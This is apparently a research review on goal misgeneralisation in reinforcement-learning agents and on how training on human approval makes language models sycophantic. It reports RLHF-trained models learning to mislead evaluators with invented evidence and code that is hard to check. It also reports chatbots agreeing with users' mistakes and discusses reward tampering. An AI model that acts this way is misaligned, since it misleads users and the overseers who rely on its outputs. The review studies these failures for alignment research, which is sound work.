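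Sometimes the training signal fits two possible goals equally well. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent had generalised by colour instead of shape, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to reach lines.

### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation. Langosco's team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates therefore gave no sign that the critic had a feature for the coin, even though training adjusts the critic directly to predict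 reward.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had lain during training. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, though it would have stopped there or come back if it had shared the critic's proxy of being at the wall. The actor's goal was apparently to move right.

The question "What does the agent want?" may therefore have no single answer, even for a small network. The critic also raises the same philosophical problem as the code feature. If a state's content depends on what learning selected it for, a high estimate means "reward is coming" and is wrong when there is a wall but no coin. On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system responds to, so the same estimate would mean something like "end wall" and be accurate.

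### An agent that could see its reward

The CoinRun agent received only the picture on the screen, so it could hardly have learned to pursue reward itself. Shah and colleagues examined an agent, trained by another team, that did receive its past reward as an input. It was trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing it for a wrong one. A partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it.

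Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, accumulating negative reward and doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent that had the goal of getting reward and could interpret the negative rewards would have stopped following and tried other orders. This is evidence that training on reward need not produce a goal of getting reward. The evidence is modest because the partner was never wrong in training, so the agent had little reason to learn what a run of negative rewards meant.

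These experiments mainly concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal in a setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal.

### Finding the cases that matter

The success with 2% of CoinRun levels raises the question of how many disagreement cases training needs and how to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these cases precisely. It calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is "proxy-distinguishing" by an amount *C* if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true return more than *C* below the best possible. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top left corner.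 A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are proxy-distinguishing.

Suppose a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, as is a larger share β of the levels the agent will meet in use. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short of the best true return by more than β*C*. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that tolerates a loss of 0.01 may never correct it. Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 showed that misgeneralization is possible when no training case separates two goals, and by this theorem it remains possible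 when a few cases do.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − the policy's return in that level.

An adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training minimises this worst-case regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use. A mouse that went to the corner regardless of where the cheese was would exceed this bound, because the adversary would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere.

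Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three maze games. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels needed a fairly large share of distinguishing ones:

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests, with reward only for opening chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

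They compared this with two methods that use regret. One stores high-regret levels and trains on them again, and the other also makes random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the editing method could calculate the best possible return exactly, it worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game, because the agent rarely did well enough on the distinguishing levels for those scores to give a good estimate. With no distinguishing levels, the editing method worked only if its edits could create some.

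The guarantee depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. If an agent writes code for the reviewer who misses overflows, an adversary would look for tasks where the agent earned less approval than it could have. An overflow in the agent's program would never lead the adversary to select a task, since the reviewer would have passed the program. So although minimax regret can separate the outcome that earned reward from things that merely accompanied it, it can't separate good work from work the evaluator mistakenly rewards.

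### Paying for being close to success

Human comparisons can distort a reward in another way, even if the evaluator sees everything clearly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider a person who prefers one clip because it ends in a more promising position. If *r* is the reward the person really cares about and *V* is the future reward they anticipate from a position, the appeal of a short clip from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

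*r*(*s*₀) + *V*(*s*₁).

The usual method for training a reward model ignores anticipation. It assumes that people add up the rewards within the clip, so it looks for a learned reward *r̂* for which the appeal is

*r̂*(*s*₀) + *r̂*(*s*₁).

When both clips start from the same position, the *s*₀ terms cancel, so with enough data the best fit makes differences in *r̂* equal to differences in *V*. The model then rewards the agent for being about to succeed. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and anticipated reward.

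Marklund and colleagues show how much harm a little of this can do with an example that has three states. A "common" state pays 0, a "means" state pays −1, and an "end" state pays a large amount *M*. From the common state, an attempt to advance succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can stay in the means state or move on to the end, after which it returns to the common state. With *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01, always advancing earns an average of

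ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.19/1.02 ≈ 0.19

per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it pays 1 in the means state. Always advancing earns about 0.21 per step in learned reward, while staying in the means state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) that Marklund and colleagues discuss. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, which it needed to complete the level. But completing the level ended the game, so the agent could earn no more reward after that. The learned reward function also gave reward for standing on the ladder's top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

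In CoinRun the reward was correct but the agent had the wrong goal. Here the agent pursued what the reward model scored highly, and the fault was in the reward model, which had learned "close to success" instead of "success". Closeness to success is a proxy that comes before the outcome, so the chain from outcome to score does not include it. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition of this confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

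### A direction for being on the right track

Language models may also track how close they are to success. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (*The Value Axis*, 2026) looked for a direction in activation space that represents how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal. They used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and a user answers "+1" or "−1" after each attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the conversations so that the player discovers the criterion at a chosen point.

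The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they subtracted the average activations before the word or mark that met the criterion from the average after it. The resulting direction distinguished "before" from "after" for 25 criteria not used to build it, with a ranking score above 0.95 (1 is perfect).

Jiang and colleagues checked every attempt against the criterion, so a paragraph earned "+1" if and only if it met the criterion. Success and approval therefore always coincided. The two are hard to separate here even in principle, because the player's task is to find the rule the user has in mind.

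Their other tests were less closely tied to a user's approval. After the model answered a competition mathematics problem, its activations lay further along the axis if it went on to express confidence in its answer, and they dropped just before it backtracked. Pushing the activations in the positive direction made backtracking less likely, and pushing them the other way made it more likely. This shows that the direction affects confidence, but it doesn't establish whether the direction represents expected correctness or expected approval, since the two usually go together.

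Across 225 programming problems, correct solutions scored higher on the axis than damaged ones. Shuffling the lines lowered the score most (by 1.05 standard deviations), followed by replacing variable names with single letters (0.69). Real bugs and syntax errors lowered it less. Renaming variables makes a program look worse to a reader but doesn't stop it from working, so on this test the axis followed how code looks at least as closely as whether it works.

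Another experiment is evidence against the axis representing only task success. The researchers trained models to pick a certain word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the axis rose from 21% to 36.2%. When they asked such a model to use that word in the names in a program, it wrote fewer comments and shorter code, as it did when they pushed its activations in the axis's positive direction. The word was irrelevant to solving the problem, so the model's apparent confidence partly reflected what training had favoured. The model may have learned to expect approval, or to associate the word with doing well without representing an evaluator.

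The axis also doesn't seem to work as a goal, since raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable it finds something.

An experiment could separate expected success from expected approval by telling the model the criterion and also that this user reliably gives "+1" to some paragraphs that break it. On those paragraphs, a feature for expected success should be low and a feature for expected approval should be high. Adding paragraphs that meet the criterion but get "−1" would let the experiment vary success and approval independently, as researchers have done with truth and belief.

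### Whether reward becomes the goal

People in AI safety disagree about whether capable agents will pursue reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value their reward signal mainly and for its own sake. On this view, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognising trash and moving towards it, but does not teach the agent what is good.

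The simplest learning rule supports part of this. If an agent took an action to which it had given probability π, and reward *R* followed, each weight *w* changes by

Δ*w* = η *R* ∂(log π)/∂*w*.

The reward determines the size and direction of the step, but it need not be an input to the network, so an agent can learn from reward without representing it. The formula has no separate term for whether the trash is gone, so it doesn't show that the agent will represent that outcome either.

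One reply to Turner's argument is that it best fits agents that only repeat what worked, while many systems also estimate future reward or plan to obtain it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state and chooses actions by calculating which sequence will yield the most reward. In such a system, a representation of reward directly controls behaviour. This reply has limits, because the CoinRun critic, a component trained to predict reward, responded to a wall.

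Another reply is that real rewards are imperfect. Wherever reward and the intended outcome differ in training, an agent that pursues reward earns more of it than one that pursues the outcome. If the agent is capable enough and meets enough such cases, the goal that best fits its experience may be reward itself. This resembles the argument that systematic label errors favour an evaluation simulator. But an agent could also earn the extra reward by learning each exception separately, for instance "write working code, in the style that passes review", without any general idea of reward.

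An intermediate proposal, from de Font Reaulx, treats reward signals as observations from which an agent infers its real target, an underlying value. Such an agent could learn from reward and still discount a reward it believed to be misleading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other goals an AI might learn. It might seek a high reward in the current episode, but it might instead want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want its developers to deploy it whatever reward it gets. These goals can coincide in training, as "coin" and "end" did.

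### Goals that come from a history of learning

Butlin's own theory gives a different sense in which these agents have goals. It builds on Dretske's view that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something. AlexNet, an image classifier, would also meet Dretske's conditions for agency, so Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system comes to produce outputs because they help it earn feedback later.

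The method called Q-learning shows how this works. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*, and after each step moves the estimate towards reducing the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the best action there and γ is a discount on later rewards. An action that earns nothing itself gains value if it leads to a state from which reward is available. Step by step, credit passes back along the whole sequence. A classifier's training never does this, because its answers don't affect which inputs come next.

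On Butlin's account, the code network has no goals, though its parts have functions. Butlin holds that a reinforcement-learning agent does have goals, and that its actions succeed or fail depending on whether they contribute to cumulative reward. On this view, the CoinRun agent fails at its goal when it runs past a coin, even though "move right" describes its behaviour perfectly.

Butlin is describing a standard that comes from the agent's history, and explicitly does not mean what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Reward can set this standard even for an agent that has no representation of reward. Turner's claim is about what the trained agent values, so Turner and Butlin could both be right. Butlin also holds that a system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's behaviour exactly would not be an agent. If so, no test of behaviour could reveal a goal in Butlin's sense,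 though tests can show what an agent will do when reward and the rewarded outcome no longer coincide.

### What would favour each side

Such tests are informative only if the agent knows about its reward and can affect it:

| Situation | An agent that pursues the outcome | An agent that pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is still possible but no longer earns reward | Keeps producing it | Stops |
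| The agent can raise its reward without producing the outcome | Leaves the reward alone | Raises it |
| The agent reads that a different outcome will now earn reward | Continues as before | Switches before any further training |

The last row is especially useful because it distinguishes a goal from a habit. If the agent switches only after many new rewards, training may have just strengthened different computations, as Turner's account predicts. An immediate switch across many unrelated tasks would suggest that the agent represents reward in general and acts on it. Researchers could look for a feature that represents reward and check whether suppressing it prevents the switch.

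Negative results are harder to interpret, because an agent that does not tamper with its score may care about the outcome, but it may also want the evaluator's approval or expect tampering to be noticed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which implies that an agent could behave well throughout training and tamper only when an opportunity arose. Evidence for Turner's view would therefore have to come from agents that understood how to tamper, had no reason to fear detection and had not been trained against tampering.

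## What training on human approval changes inside language models

Chatbot developers often have no correct answer to reward. They start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and usually train it to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The evaluator's choice is the training signal, as it was for the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. Comparing a model before and after these stages can show whether it learns to please evaluators in ways that make it less accurate, and whether training changes its features or only how it uses them.

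### From comparisons to a score

Developers often turn the comparisons into a reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes the usual design. A language model reads a prompt and an answer, which produces a list of activations *h* at the last word. A chatbot would use *h* to choose the next word, but the reward model uses it to calculate a single score,

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, training adjusts the network to reduce

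−ln σ(*r*A − *r*B),

where σ is the same function that a linear probe uses. The scoring head is in effect such a probe, with raters' choices as its labels. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best difference in score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether or not A is true.

The score can still depend on a feature for truth, as well as features for length, politeness or agreement with the user. *w* does not reliably show how much each feature influences the score. Nadaf took the components of two reward models and compared the contribution that *w* implies for each component with the effect of swapping its activity. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

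### What raters reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

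To find out whether raters encourage this, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 properties, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. A single property changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by up to about 6 percentage points when the other properties were held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive properties, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

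Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgments. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the mistake. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters who could not look anything up were also less reliable on harder misconceptions.

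This reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the team placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation, with no change to its weights. This suggests that the model carried more information about truth than its score normally reflected.

However, agreement is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.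 But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2.3 points.

If users are usually right, a model could learn to agree with them even when its raters reward correctness and make few mistakes. Agreement would be a proxy that matches correctness in most of the training data.

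### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Another model wrote Python programs. Experienced programmers had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own test cases.

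For the passages, the team trained two reward models, one on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so they based the programming reward on how programmers had checked the programs. The programmers had typically run two or three simple tests and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers, which would expose an overflow in many languages. The team therefore rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

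| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. They spent at least as long on the models' outputs after training as before, so they had not become careless. The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and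 colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

These are disagreement cases, and the models' behaviour moved toward approval. As with the robot hand, a habit could explain this without any feature for approval. Here the habit could be quoting statistics. A probe that had detected planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models. Its direction came from the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe may have missed a truth feature with a different direction, or the models may not have represented that their answers were wrong.

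### Warmth without approval

Training can make a model agree with users more even when it doesn't use human approval as a signal. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models to imitate them. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In a separate analysis, it was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 6.8 points when the question had no personal context.

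Training two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies had little effect on errors or reduced them, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the extra errors. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They had apparently kept most of their knowledge but used it less when a user was upset or mistaken. One explanation is that warm speakers in human writing are less likely to contradict people, so a model that imitates their style also becomes less likely to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so this explanation is a guess.

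### When deference appears

To find the stage at which deference arises, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option directly. They then separated two quantities that a simple count of changed answers would mix together:

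gap = ln *p*(model's own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a user's claim pushes a model by 2 toward the suggested answer. A model that splits its probability 73% to 27% between the two answers has a gap of about 1 and will change its answer, while one that splits it 95% to 5% has a gap of about 2.9 and will not. Post-training (all the stages after the base model) made the models' lead over their second choice two to twenty times as large. A chatbot may therefore change its answer less often than its base model simply because it starts with a larger lead, even if the user's claim pushes it just as much.

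Every base model tested already shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt. The relative influence of different sources was also much the same before and after post-training. For example, a professor had more influence than a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the same source had more influence in the base and post-trained models in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the shift came from simply repeating an option, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Post-training greatly increased the influence of professors and users in some model families but left it roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1.

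The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin and began with supervised fine-tuning. When a user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the three base models that could be tested mostly kept it. Every post-trained version gave it up more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Later preference training reduced this behaviour in the Tülu 3 models, but each later stage increased it in OLMo 2.

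Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the sycophancy to preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerged during direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training the chatbot to imitate only the better answers produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Six methods that also used the worse answers produced at least as large an increase as the original training, so the contrast within each pair seems to matter. The stage at which sycophancy appears thus depends on the kind of sycophancy and on the training recipe.

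Yao and colleagues measured only answer probabilities, so their results do not show where in the network deference arises. They cite other researchers who found a direction for sycophancy very early in OLMo 3's pretraining that persisted unchanged in the finished chatbot. If that finding is correct, preference training may often strengthen the influence of an existing feature instead of creating a new one.

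### When deference is reasonable

A user's belief is also evidence. Suppose a model gives option A an 80% chance and option B a 20% chance, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions picks B. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A fall from 4 to

4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7,

which is a probability of 63%. The model should become less confident but still answer A. If the user were right 90% of the time, the odds would fall to 0.44 and the model should switch. A shift toward the user can therefore come from a model that is tracking the truth.

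In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate sycophancy from updating on evidence by changing who holds a belief. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, then asked again after stating that a named third party expected it, and again after the user said "I believe" it. The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether they were culturally acceptable. A model that treated the belief only as evidence should respond about equally to both people, so they measure sycophancy as the extra shift when the belief is the user's. The table gives shifts in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

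| Model | Shift when a third party holds the belief | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

Starting from 50%, the extra shift would take GPT-4o mini to about 52% and the smallest Llama model to about 76%. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift also occurred in the third-party control, so a test without that control would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

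The control is imperfect. A user may know more about their own situation than a third party does, which would make some of the extra shift reasonable. But mentioning a single third party's view may also hint at the user's own view, and the comparison would then subtract some sycophancy along with the effect of the evidence.

Atwell and colleagues therefore used a second measure, based on the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the model's initial probability to give the probability it should reach. Sycophancy added to the error if the model was already more confident than this, but could bring a less confident model closer to the correct probability by accident. Both measures use stated probabilities and require no assumptions about internal states.

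By the same reasoning, a user's objection should overturn fewer of the answers that a model holds firmly, because the objection has more to outweigh. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" in the pushback experiments, every post-trained version of OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest correct answers. The finished Qwen2.5 chatbot came closer to rational updating and changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

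### One direction or several

If training on approval gave a model a single feature for pleasing the user, that feature should be active both when the user is wrong about a fact and when the user merely wants agreement with an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this prediction in two fully trained chatbots. In each conversation, the assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion. The user then pushed back, and the model under study either kept the assistant's position or gave in to the user.

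They trained probes to distinguish the two outcomes from the activations at the end of the conversation. A score of 0.5 again means guessing.

| Trained on → tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to use largely the same direction for giving way on opinions and on facts, while Llama's directions are mostly separate. Interventions supported this. Pushing Llama's activations along the direction for opinions changed how often it gave way on opinions by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 along the direction for facts. In Gemma, either direction worked about equally well for both.

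The team recorded activations after the model had replied, so a probe might detect the wording of a concession rather than its cause. The interventions changed the replies themselves, which partly addresses this concern. But the study included no base models, so it cannot show whether training on preferences created these directions, merged them or left them unchanged. The results are still evidence against assuming that all chatbots share one approval feature.

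### A changed feature or a changed readout

Training can make a model more sycophantic in two ways. Suppose a model endorses a claim when the score

*z* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂

is positive. Here *a*₁ is the activity of a feature for truth (1 for true claims and −1 for false ones), and *a*₂ is the activity of a feature for whether the user believes the claim. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the model rejects a false claim that the user believes, because *z* = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. If training raises the second weight to 3, *z* becomes 1 and the model endorses the claim. The truth feature still responds to truth, and only the readout has changed. Alternatively, training could leave the weights alone but make the first feature active for whatever the user believes, in which case its content has plausibly changed.

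A change in the readout and a change in the feature can produce the same behavior, but they call for different remedies. If only the readout changed, developers could still recover the truth with a probe or retrain the readout, but if the feature itself changed, the same probe would pick up the user's opinion. Theories of content complicate this distinction a little. On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what the processes that use it need to do their job, so a long history of being used to gain approval could change what a feature represents even if its activity stayed the same.

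*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what probes could detect in six base models and their post-trained versions with what the models answered, though not for sycophancy. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The score, *d*′, is 0 for guessing and negative if a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with median scores from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near zero or below, and post-training lowered those scores by 0.34 on average.

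Post-training impaired the readout of authorship but improved the readout of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes identified the true negated statements almost perfectly before and after post-training. The base model of Apertus ranked false ones above true ones in its answers (−0.88), but after supervised fine-tuning its answers reached the highest score the test could register (4.54).

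To locate the change, Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned versions on the same prompt and copied internal states from one to the other at chosen words. Copying the states at the text itself transfers what a model made of the text, while copying the states after the text transfers how it took up the question. Halfway through Apertus, the authorship scores for textbook summaries were:

| Version giving the answer | Unaltered | With the other version's states at the text | With the other version's states after the text |
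|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

At this depth, the difference between the versions lay almost entirely in the states at the words after the text. In earlier layers of Apertus, however, the states at the text itself carried part of it. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states at a negated statement transferred up to 82% of the repair, so training had changed how that model represented the statement. Readout therefore accounts for most of the change in some cases, but not all of it. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes carried over less well to sycophantic lies after chat training, which also suggests some change in the representation.

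To test whether labels can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article, with correct labels, random labels, or labels that marked formal writing as AI-written.

| Added labels | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Short chats |
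|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formal means AI | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on newspapers and textbooks but made their answers on chats worse than guessing. A probe trained on the base model to detect AI-written news also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores predicted the fine-tuned models' answers to individual chats (correlation 0.68, against 0.04 after training on random labels). The models had apparently learned to use a feature that tracked authorship in news but was misleading elsewhere. Probes applied at the text worked almost equally well on the base and fine-tuned models, so the representation of the text had changed little.

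This is good evidence that a small training signal can select which existing feature a model's answers use, and that correct labels can select a proxy. To find out whether preference training similarly selects between truth and the user's belief, researchers would need to run the same tests on false claims that users believe.

### What undisclosed training data hide

Comparing two versions of a model measures the combined effect of everything its developers did in between. For many open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, researchers in these studies had only the base model and the finished chatbot, so they could not tell whether a change came from example conversations, human preferences, AI preferences or later reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share a base model but respond differently to pushback. The difference must come from post-training, but Yao and colleagues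 could not determine which part of it was responsible.

Even the base model may not be a clean baseline. Laubrock suggests that the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models could already judge negated statements because their pretraining data included instruction-like text. If pretraining data also include conversations with earlier chatbots, a base model can pick up some of those chatbots' deference before anyone rates its answers.

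Without the data, researchers also cannot check how often the raters approved of false claims. If a chatbot agrees with its users' mistakes, the raters may have rewarded this directly, or they may have rewarded agreement only with users who were right, which the model then generalised too far. Better-informed raters would help in the first case, and more examples of users who are wrong would help in the second.

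Open training data make these questions easier to study but have not settled them. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge authorship. This fits the pattern in which fine-tuning repaired true-or-false judgments and impaired authorship judgments. Yet training on about 2% of those conversations did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgments. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy, but this only weakly affected how sycophantic the model was. A more direct experiment would train copies of one base model on preference pairs that differ only in whether raters reward true answers, agreeable answers or both. It would then compare the copies' features and readouts on claims that the user is wrong about.
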